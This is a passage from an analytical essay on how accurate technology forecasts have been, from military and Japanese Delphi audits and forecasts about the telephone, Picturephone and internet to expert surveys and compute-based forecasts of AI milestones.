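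Both tests treat the statements as independent, but many overlap. Several of the information statements describe a single development, a network that gives commanders a live picture of the battlefield. In one, commanders see every enemy vehicle on a screen; in another, they click on targets to direct attacks; in a third, they stay linked to the picture while on the move. Once the network existed, most of these statements were likely to come true together. The *P* values therefore make the evidence for a gap look stronger than it is.

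The physical list also contains two pairs of contradictory statements. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. The other pair conflicts in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At least one statement in each pair had to be wrong, but this explains little of the gap, because removing one complete failure from each pair would raise the physical average only from 0.65 to about 0.68.

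Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to research directions that were still active and promising. This is a very weak test, because a technology can stay promising for decades without ever working.

### A technology that worked and one that spread

The 45% and the 0.76 are hard to compare, partly because the two sets of judges defined success differently. Nuclear excavation shows how much the definition matters. In 1962 the US government's Project Plowshare set off a 104-kiloton nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert. It dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep, so it worked as a way of moving earth. It also spread radioactive fallout over several states. The programme ended in 1977 without having built a canal or harbour.

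Kahn and Wiener published their list five years after that explosion, so the capability already existed. Albright's panel still put the item among the four worst, perhaps partly because it also covered power generation and other uses. Kott and Perconti's rule required only a successful demonstration, so a forecast of nuclear excavation alone might have counted as entirely true. Mullins similarly distinguishes the forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, which came true, from the forecast that they would be commonplace, which did not.

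"Pervasive business use of computers" was a forecast about use, and it came true. A firm could buy a computer without anyone else's consent, and falling prices gave more firms a reason to buy one. By contrast, a builder who wanted to blast out a harbour with a nuclear bomb had to get the bomb from the government and persuade the people living downwind. The forecast of satellite broadcasts to homes was also partly about use, so Albright's 45% is not the success rate for capability forecasts alone.

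### Why information technology did better

A much larger set of forecasts from Japan can help explain the gap. Roughly every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked experts to estimate when particular technologies will arrive. It uses *Delphi surveys*, in which the experts see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how panels of experts checked the first five surveys and recorded why forecasts had failed, which neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti did systematically.

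The panels judged about 70% of the topics at least partly realised, but most of those were only partly realised. Twenty years after each survey, between 10% and 28% of the topics were fully realised and another 36% to 63% were partly realised, according to *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所). "Partly" could mean very little. In 2009 the panels gave that rating to "artificial intelligence technology" that mimics the brain's thought process. The institute's later check of 1,596 topics, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), again found about 70% at least partly realised.

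Information and communication technology again had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did badly. This pattern has at least four possible explanations.

**Fewer physical and regulatory limits.** Barriers to adoption can't explain the whole gap. Kott and Perconti's rule removed most of them, since one tested system in any advanced country was enough, and the gap was still 22 points. (Some political influence remains, because governments decide which prototypes to pay for.)

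Physical limits probably matter more. Lasers and electromagnetic guns were in the lowest-scoring category. But the gap between the "information" and "physical" groups is not a clean comparison of information with energy and matter. The "information" group includes an electromagnetic pulse weapon, a microwave beam weapon and a jammer powerful enough to destroy electronics. All three are in cyber and electronic warfare, where the eight statements averaged 0.94, so every statement got roughly half credit or more. The "physical" group includes automatic target recognition, which is mostly computing.

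In the Japanese surveys, the obstacles varied by field. Yokoo reports that technical problems held back more than 75% of the failed topics in medicine and health care. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. Public opposition and other social problems also stopped some projects, such as the disposal of high-level nuclear waste, which experts had expected by 2009.

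Albright thinks the best explanation for computing's high score is sustained falls in cost, because cheaper and more capable equipment makes new applications possible and lets more people experiment with them. But computing was only one of nine fields, so anything else unusual about it would explain its score equally well. Kott and Perconti's results don't clearly support the explanation either, because command and control depends heavily on cheap computing but scored lowest of the three information categories.

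Forecasters can also be wrong about a technology whose cost is falling if they pick the wrong version of it. Solar modules, for example, have fallen steeply in price. In 1987 the Japanese experts expected large amorphous silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 20% to be in practical use by 1998. In 1992 they moved the date to 2004, but the cells weren't in practical use by then either.

Programmers can test and change software many times a day, while engineers may need years to build and test a new missile. This difference could explain much of the gap, but none of the audits recorded how quickly or cheaply people could try out new designs. The Japanese surveys also contain a counterexample. The experts expected better verification methods to allow the rapid development of large, error-free software by 2009. That failed for technical reasons, although software is about the easiest thing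 to revise.

**Looser wording.** One information statement in Kott and Perconti's list, "Multispectral sensors will be available", is very easy to satisfy, while a physical statement describes a crewed combat vehicle that an aircraft can carry more than 1,500 kilometres at up to 200 kilometres an hour. There are exceptions on both sides, such as an information statement that gives a figure of about 20 seconds for updates to the battlefield picture and a physical one that is just "A system will provide Theater Missile Defense".

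The Japanese surveys suggest a more specific version of this explanation. Forecasts of what people would do with computer networks, such as book travel worldwide and search electronic libraries, came true. Forecasts of particular equipment, such as a worldwide network based on the digital telephone standard ISDN and optical memory cards for digital books, often failed because another technology served the same purpose. Rival technologies were a more common reason for failure in computing and electronics than in other fields. If several designs can provide the same service, a forecaster can correctly predict the service without knowing which design will win.

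The existing data rule out adoption barriers as the only cause, but they can't separate the effects of falling costs, cheap iteration and physical limits, because computing had an advantage in all three. The effect of wording would be easier to test, because Kott and Perconti published all 81 statements and new judges could rate how specific each one is without knowing its score. If the gap disappeared among equally specific statements, wording would be the best explanation.

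### Technologies that the forecasters missed

Neither audit counted false negatives, meaning important technologies that emerged but were not forecast. Kott and Perconti say this is perhaps a far more serious limitation than the difficulty of interpreting the forecast statements. A country that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it when an enemy already has it.

Forecasters who are too cautious about a fast-moving field will see most of their predictions come true but miss much else that happens. *The future is not what it used to be* concludes that electronics was the one area where someone extrapolating from 1966 would have expected too little.

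The Japanese experts were too cautious about biology. In the 1992 survey they expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised. Shortly before scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from a body cell, the experts gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock this way. Yokoo attributes such errors partly to the Delphi method, which reports the median answer and so hides the few experts who expect a breakthrough sooner.

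Forecasters had at least listed cloning. To find the technologies that none of them listed, an auditor would have to list the most important military technologies of 2020 without looking at the old forecasts, then check how many the forecasters had mentioned.

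## How people would use new technologies

A forecast about how people will use a technology can fail even if the technology gets built, because people may not buy it, may use it for something else, or may react in ways that change its effects. None of the well-known audits cleanly compares forecasts of use with forecasts of capability. Wise's comparison of technologies with their effects comes close, as does Arb's scoring of three science-fiction writers, who did better on technology itself than on its interaction with the economy or culture (51% against 35%). Kott and Perconti thought many of their sources' forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020 were "exceptionally prescient", but they scored only the forecasts about technology.

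A forecast of how people will use a future machine can fail because the machine never appears, so the gap in Arb's scores doesn't have to mean that people are harder to predict than machines. Suppose forecasters are right about half of the machines they predict, and right about how people use 70% of the machines that do appear. Only 35% of their forecasts about use come true, even though they are better at predicting people than machines. A fairer test uses forecasts about technologies that already worked at the time, such as the telephone, AT&T's Picturephone, the electric motor and the internet.

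### The telephone

The closest thing to an audit of use claims is a 1983 study by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, describe how Pool collected 186 predictions about the telephone, made over 65 years, and sorted them into four types:

- people will use the telephone in a certain way
- people will use it in a certain way, and society will change as a result
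- society will change once telephones are common
- anything else

The first three types are all use claims, so this coding can't show whether use claims did worse than capability claims. Few of the predictions contained any market analysis. Pool's main finding was that the best predictions came from people who considered the market and the technology together. In 1878, for example, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network of wires that would link homes, shops and offices through a central exchange. Journalists and reformers, not telephone developers or police experts, predicted that telephones would defeat crime.

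Bell had an advantage over the journalists because his company could build the network he described, but being in the business helped much less with predicting what people would say to each other. Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, argues that telephone companies wrongly assumed people would use their product like the telegraph because they saw it as the telegraph's descendant. Early advertisements recommended the telephone for ordering groceries and sending urgent messages, and companies complained about frivolous calls, according to a University of Houston page on the telephone's history.

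Telephone companies began to promote social calls only in the 1920s. Reed (2000), reviewing Fischer's *America Calling*, reports that managers changed their advertising after they realised that Americans were buying cars instead of telephones. Fischer concludes that consumers ultimately decide a technology's main uses.

Advertisements are imperfect evidence of what telephone companies expected, because they show what the companies wanted customers to do. Many companies charged a flat rate for local service, so a long chat occupied the line without earning more money. They might have discouraged gossip for that reason, even if they knew customers liked it. But that would not explain why they were slow to promote sociable long-distance calls, which earned more the longer they lasted.

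An essay quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) argues from the telephone, the car and the internet that people usually use a new technology to do things they have always wanted to do, including staying in touch. But the essay gives books and television as exceptions, so someone applying the rule to a new invention would still have to guess whether it would be another exception.

### The Picturephone

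AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, launched its Picturephone service for offices in 1970, starting in Pittsburgh. The company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. Engadget puts the number in use by 1973 at about 450, and that year AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationally. BizTech (2017) reports that Pittsburgh had only five by July 1974. Even if all 450 had stayed in use until 1975, the forecast for that year would have been more than 200 times too high.

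AT&T's Picturephone did what the company said it would, although the picture was small, black and white, and slightly out of sync with the sound. People who knew the company disagree about why the product failed. Michael Noll, an engineer who later did market research at AT&T, wrote in 1992 that the reasons "had little to do with either technology or cost". According to *The PicturePhone*, NYU's online exhibit about his work, when he asked lecture audiences about video calls, some people wanted to see the other person, but hardly anyone wanted to be seen. Businesses mainly wanted to send each other documents and graphics, and the fax machine later let them do this without video. Noll also thought that once senior managers had committed to a product, their company's market researchers would report only the good news.

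AT&T's corporate historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, agrees that people disliked being seen, but he also blames the price and the shortage of people to call, a "chicken-and-egg problem" (Uenuma 2020, *The Long History of Video Chats*). The service cost $160 a month, or over $1,000 in 2020 money, and included only 30 minutes of calls. At the end of the first year, a customer in Pittsburgh could call at most 32 other sets in the city.

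Later events favour Hochheiser's explanation. People took up video calls once most phones and laptops had a camera and a call cost almost nothing, which they wouldn't have done if they simply didn't want to be seen. Zoom said it had added 100 million participants in the first three weeks of April 2020. Lockdowns explain that surge, but the media scholar Lisa Parks told Uenuma that such technologies were already part of everyday life before the pandemic.

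AT&T's critics were also wrong about how people would use video calling. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written when internet video was already becoming routine, described video calling as "a niche product at best" and said that most people don't want it. *Prospects for video telephony* (1995), a reply to Noll, came much closer. It reviewed research on video at work and at home, including field trials in which people had kept using their video phones, and predicted that routine social calls would become the main use at home.

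People did eventually make video calls in huge numbers, so an auditor could reasonably classify AT&T's mistake as a timing error. But this took around four decades longer than AT&T expected, and people made the calls on devices and networks it had not planned for. *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) concludes from the videophone's history that products which depend on a complex system face more obstacles than stand-alone ones. Unlike a pocket calculator, a videophone is useless to its first buyer until someone else has one too.

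### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, at a time when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. By David's figures, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about half roughly two decades later.

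The delay came largely from the way factories had been designed around steam. One large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, which all ran at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them. A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept all these constraints and gained little.

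The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine considers the greater output from the same labour and capital more important. Productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, nearly 40 years after the first generating stations.

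To get these gains, owners had to redesign or replace buildings that still worked. Suppose a factory lasts 40 years, its owner changes the layout only when rebuilding, and the ages of existing factories are evenly spread. Ten years after the better layout becomes available, only about a quarter of factories will have it, even if every owner agrees it is better.

Someone in 1881 could have correctly predicted that factories would run on electricity but wrongly expected it to transform their output by 1900, even though the motors worked. David's account explains this delay well, but it covers one case chosen in hindsight, and the 40-year delay is not a general rule. A technology that fits into existing buildings and routines could raise productivity much sooner.

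### Predictions about the internet

Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, taken from the *New York Times*, *Wired*, Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital* and other popular sources. The mix of types was similar to the telephone's, though somewhat more of the internet predictions were about how people would use it. Book and Frontani chose not to grade the predictions, because most were worded too loosely to measure.

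Their study was part of a larger project by Elon University and the Pew Research Center. Pew's *Why Predictions Matter* (2005) introduces a book based on the project's collection of predictions from 1990 to 1995. Elon and Pew later surveyed experts about the internet's future. Those surveys would be better material for an audit than press quotations because many people responded to the same written statements.

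A few of the 244 predictions contain numbers. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted around 1994 that it would have 300 million users by the end of the decade. Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. The actual number in 2000 was roughly 400 million, so Cerf was fairly close and Negroponte was too high by a factor of about 2.5. Both men knew the technology well and were extrapolating very fast growth.

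Some predictions about particular uses were good. Book and Frontani note that forecasters in 1993 correctly expected people to look up their bank records and buy airline tickets online. People already did these things by other means, and the internet made them more convenient.

Predictions about society did less well, at least where anyone can judge them. Bob Smith, an engineer, told *Wired* that living without the global network in 2015 would be like living without electricity, which was close to the truth in rich countries. He also predicted that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent feature of life by 2015. That prediction is either wrong or impossible to grade, because online groups have contributed to violence but it is hard to say what would count as a conflict between the two kinds of community.

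Tim Berners-Lee invented the web for scientists and others to exchange serious work. When Marc Andreessen and colleagues released Mosaic, a graphical browser, in 1993, Berners-Lee worried that it would clog the network and encourage people to use the web for fun. Andreessen thought ordinary people would use the web only if it had pictures. His commercial browser had 1.1 million users within ten months of its launch in 1994. As with the telephone, people who knew the technology thoroughly disagreed about what it was for, and the more sociable and entertaining use came to dominate.

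### The 1997 forecasts for 2025

Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines published a book in 1997 about how science and technology would reshape society by 2025. It came out of a three-year project for 18 large organisations. Its framework was a list of 107 forecasts, 83 of which the team considered highly probable. In 2009, Hines, in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, graded all of them:

| Grade in 2009 | Forecasts | Share |
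|---|---|---|
| Already happening | 4 | 4% |
| Coming soon | 8 | 8% (rounded up from 7.5%) |
| On track for 2025 | 71 | 66% |
| Needs a boost | 24 | 22% |

Only four forecasts had come true by 2009. The shares graded "on track" and "needs a boost" match the "correct" and "essentially correct" shares in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, which appears to describe the same exercise. Hines defined "needs a boost" as not currently on course but still plausible. If these are the same grades, a forecast that was behind schedule in 2009 was later labeled "essentially correct".

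Hines also graded generously. He rated as "on track" a forecast that energy use per person in the advanced nations would be 66% of its 1990 level. He wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he expected a conservation movement. More than a dozen other futurists graded the list, and their scores were lower on average. The two sets of scores were nearly the same on automation and information technology. They differed most on management of the global environment and on worldwide tensions, where much depends on what governments do.

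The target year has now passed, and several of the forecasts rated "on track" clearly failed. There is no global currency, nobody waters dry coasts with Antarctic icebergs, and fuel cells are not a predominant source of power. Energy use per person in rich countries has fallen since 1990, but by much less than a third overall. But machine translation works for many practical purposes, and artificial intelligence helps both professionals and ordinary workers, as the team expected. The team's forecast of a world population of 8.4 billion, which Hines marked down, was also close to the actual figure of about 8.2 billion.

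Another forecast was that 40% of the workforce would be working outside the traditional office by 2020 or 2025. Although it gives a number and a date, its accuracy depends on whether working from home one day a week counts. A pandemic also caused much of the shift, which the team had expected to come from a gradual change in office culture.

### Why use claims fail

Hines's explanations for his grades show what he thought was holding the weaker forecasts back. The main obstacle was technical for only about five of the 24 forecasts that needed a boost, such as the prediction that scientists would bring back the mastodon. Most of the others depended on governments, costs, birth rates or what people would accept. This doesn't prove that social obstacles are more common in general, because many of the 107 forecasts were about society. But his comments and the cases above suggest five ways a claim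 about use can fail even when the technology works.

People may not adopt a new technology if they have a *substitute* that is good enough. The team expected fully automated factories to be common, but Hines found that employers could still hire plenty of cheap labour in emerging markets. A forecaster who considers only whether the new machine works will miss this, because adoption also depends on how it compares with the alternative.

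A technology may also need *complementary investment*, meaning spending on other things that make it useful. Electric motors needed new factory layouts. Highways that exchange information with vehicles, which the 1997 team expected to be widespread, need equipment along the road as well as in the car. Hines thought that early parts of these highways were appearing, but that politicians gained little from paying for infrastructure.

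*New purposes* are hard to foresee because users often discover them after buying the product for another reason. Overlooking them can make a forecast of adoption too low. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. Forecasters therefore can't correct for past mistakes by lowering every estimate of adoption.

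Law and taste can stop people from using something that works, as they did with nuclear excavation. Hines thought that food tailored to each person's tastes and medical needs was technically on course, but that the public had not accepted it. The team had reviewed older forecasts and found that food predictions from the 1990s looked much like those from the 1970s. Hines admits that the team should have learned from this before predicting that people in rich countries would eat substantially less animal protein.

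Technologies also have *second-order effects*, because other people respond to their use. A telephone lets a victim call the police faster, but it also lets criminals plan together. The reformers who expected it to defeat crime seem to have considered only the first effect. Predicting the net result requires knowing how strongly each group will respond, which neither engineering knowledge nor a sales forecast provides.

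Some predictions about use can fail in more of these ways than others. A prediction that people will do a familiar task with a cheaper tool, such as buying airline tickets online, is most likely to fail because of substitutes or the cost of switching. A prediction about crime, democracy or community life can fail in all five ways.

### Mental health care

A forecasting exercise from 1981 did better than most of the cases above. According to Kott and Perconti, its organisers predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) found that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

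The result looks less impressive against a baseline of "no change", and how much less depends on the direction of the five errors. If the experts expected all five to happen and none did, only four of the 18 scenarios came true, and a "no change" forecast would have been right 14 times, more often than the experts. If the experts expected none of the five and all of them happened, 14 scenarios came true, and a "no change" forecast would have been right only four times.

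A second exercise suggests that the less flattering case is a real possibility. In 1987, Frederick Parente asked 50 licensed professionals about 31 scenarios for cognitive rehabilitation, a therapy that helps people recover mental abilities after a brain injury. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) found that about 80% of the predictions about whether something would happen were right. But when the professionals were wrong, they had significantly more often expected something that did not happen than missed something that did. The predicted dates were usually accurate to within one to five years.

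Both results are still good for a 30-year horizon, and what happens in health care depends on patients, practitioners and funders as well as on technology. The professionals in the second exercise were more like Bell than like the journalists who wrote about telephones and crime, because they knew the daily practice of their field and could influence its development. However, independent judges might have been stricter. Parente helped to run both audits, and the second relied partly on the judgment of 12 professionals, most of whom had worked in the field since the original survey.

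Kott and Perconti also cite a set of ten-year forecasts that Halal (2013) checked. Each forecast gave the year when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and the dates were typically off by no more than about three years. These are the simplest kind of claim about use, since they cover how many people will adopt a technology but not what people will do with it or how it will change their lives. The check also apparently relied on experts' opinions about when adoption had reached 30%.

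### Feasibility and social consequences

In his short post *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser thinks futurists have been far more accurate than educated opinion about what would become technically feasible, though often too optimistic about dates. But he sees little ability, in futurists or anyone else, to predict a technology's long-term social consequences or which feasible products will be popular. He says this is an impression from reading many old predictions and histories, and that a systematic survey would be expensive.

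Futurists' better record on technology than on society comes partly from a generous scoring rule. When nobody has yet shown whether a technology is feasible, Muehlhauser checks whether expert opinion has moved towards the futurists' view. Futurists can therefore get credit for an invention before anyone has built it, and no similar rule helps their predictions about society.

The evidence on popular products is mixed. AT&T badly misjudged the Picturephone, and its critics misjudged video calls. Book and Frontani mention a study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to predict which technologies would succeed. But *Prospects for video telephony* was right about home use, and in the Japanese surveys, forecasts of what people would do with computer networks often came true when forecasts of particular equipment failed. "Little ability" therefore seems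 too strong a description of forecasts about familiar activities over a decade or two. It better fits forecasts of lasting effects on society, although those are also the hardest to grade.

A direct test would take technologies that did arrive and collect what each forecaster had said about their adoption, purpose and social effects. Judges who didn't know the forecasters' names would score these claims alongside equally specific capability claims from the same people. They would also need a baseline, such as "people will use it for whatever they used its predecessor for". The telephone companies assumed almost exactly this when they treated the telephone as a better telegraph, so the baseline would not have been hard to beat in that case. Muehlhauser would be wrong if the claims about social effects beat their baseline by as much as the capability claims beat theirs.

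## Dates for human-level AI and other AI milestones

AT&T already had a working Picturephone when it forecast how many people would subscribe. People who forecast when human-level AI will arrive have no working system to start from, and they disagree about what building one would take. Many therefore extrapolate something measurable, such as the computing power used to train AI models. They guess how much of it human-level AI would need, then work out when the trend will reach that amount.

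### How a wrong threshold becomes a wrong date

Suppose a quantity now stands at $C_0$ and grows $g$-fold a year. It reaches a threshold $T$ after $t$ years, where

$$t = \frac{\ln(T/C_0)}{\ln g}.$$

If human-level AI really needs $k$ times as much as the forecaster assumed, the threshold becomes $kT$, and the date slips by

$$\text{years off} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

If the estimated requirement is wrong by a factor of 100, the forecast date will be off by 3.3 years if the quantity grows fourfold a year, but by 9.8 years if it grows 1.6-fold a year.

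| Requirement wrong by a factor of | Years off at 1.6-fold growth | Years off at 4-fold growth | Years off at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 3.7 |

The physical compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, according to John Crox's 2025 article *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. At that rate, even a large error in estimating how much compute a milestone requires shifts its forecast date by only a few years.

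A wrong growth rate can cause a larger error, because it changes the length of the whole wait. Crossing a millionfold gap takes 29 years at 1.6-fold annual growth and ten years at fourfold annual growth. A forecaster who expects the slower rate and gets the faster one is 19 years off, even if the threshold is exactly right.

The formula also assumes that reaching the threshold is enough. If researchers don't know how to turn that much computing power into a capable machine, the date can pass without one.

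### Simon and the other early forecasters

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon also expected a computer to write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. That milestone is harder to date because the date depends on which critics count.

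Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), a separate Open Philanthropy study that traced many early AI predictions to their sources, dates it to 1960, though people usually cite it from a 1965 book. Machines could not do this by 1980 or 1985. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep an advantage in rough physical environments and face-to-face services. In 1980, people still held those jobs and nearly all others.

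The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994 (give or take ten years), 16 years later than his earlier guess.

Other famous examples are weaker evidence than they look. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, other researchers said the journalist had invented quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

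Muehlhauser thinks the peak of AI hype lasted from 1956 to about 1973, and that the failure of those early hopes made most experts cautious for a long time afterwards. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that do one narrow commercial job, rather than human-level AI.

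Opinion was divided even near the end of the first wave. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was right that it would not happen by 2022.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 were much like older ones that had already failed.

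This suggests that expertise in AI did little to help people predict when human-level AI would arrive. But collections like this contain few independent opinions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

No AI can yet do everything people can, so every forecast date for human-level AI that has passed was too early, and no forecast can yet have proved too late. A 1970 forecast of 2200 may turn out to be further off than Simon's, but nobody can score it yet. Narrower milestones that AI has already reached are a fairer test, because forecasts of them can be too early or too late.

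### What AI researchers expected

The longest series of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each milestone, the median answer is the year by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of succeeding.

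The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared these medians with what had happened. He counted six milestones as early and six as late, which suggests no bias either way. In his table, eleven milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached eleven by then, but only five were in both groups. The researchers had predicted the overall pace well but not which abilities would come first. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as anyone by 2021, and neither had happened. They didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs or answer open-ended factual questions until 2026, but it did both by 2022.

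Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022 with about 740 respondents, most of them new. Alexander, writing in 2023, found nine milestones early and none late. Every median date was 2024 or later, so any milestone that AI had already reached had to count as early, and none could count as late. The result still counts against the respondents, because they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

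Some of the nine had even happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents put that milestone in 2027. They may have suspected a trick question. That excuse doesn't cover the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. (The grading is subjective, too. Alexander's second table no longer counts two of the eleven milestones that his first table marked as achieved.)

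A similar group of experts may have gone from roughly right to far too slow partly because of Platt's Law, the half-joking observation that people always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Respondents may use a number of years to express how hard something sounds. If so, they will give much the same number whenever someone asks, and the date will recede as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away, so the result seems to fall about halfway between the two.

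### The same question in different words

The surveys also asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The questions describe nearly the same situation, but the answers were decades apart. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and those for 2016 come from Alexander.

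| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier. Changing the wording of the question moved the answer by at least five times as much. A forecast that depends this much on wording is weak evidence of when the event will happen, although comparing two surveys with the same wording can still show which way opinion is moving.

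Even the single dates in the table depend partly on the analyst. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst then has to fit a full probability curve to each set of answers and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgment.

### The famous mathematics problem

The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. Their median date for AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 in 2016 to 2037 in 2022. The December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers about the harder task of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

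In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The 2024 median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, and the median forecast for publishable theorems was about 40 years too late in 2016 and 11 years too late in 2022. AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so this was not just one lucky result.

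An event with a 50% chance of happening by 2054 could still have happened early. If the chance were the same every year, a 30-year median would imply a probability of about 4% for the first 21 months. Most respondents probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones, so they would have given an even lower probability. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast was closer, but it also counted helping to solve a problem, which is easier than solving one.

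Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. AI was already getting better at solving hard problems with known answers, but he had expected a larger gap between doing that and having new ideas. His theory of how these abilities depend on one another was reasonable but wrong, and extrapolating test scores more carefully would not have been enough to correct it.

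### The inputs to the biological anchors forecast

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a project could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. She showed how she arrived at a date, which survey respondents don't have to do, so anyone can check the parts of her forecast separately.

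Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) gives the central estimate for each, in arithmetic operations, assuming 2020 algorithms. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations.

| Anchor | What it assumes training is like | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
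| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15–20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes up to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes up to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15–20% |
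| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Summaries disagree about whether the short horizon got 15% and the long horizon 20%, or the reverse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

In the other half of the report, Cotra forecast how much computing a project could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training runs would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. Together, the post-2025 rates imply that *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

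These inputs gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. The lowest and highest anchors in the table are 33 years apart at 2.5-fold growth, but would be 12 years apart at 12-fold growth.

### Which inputs were wrong

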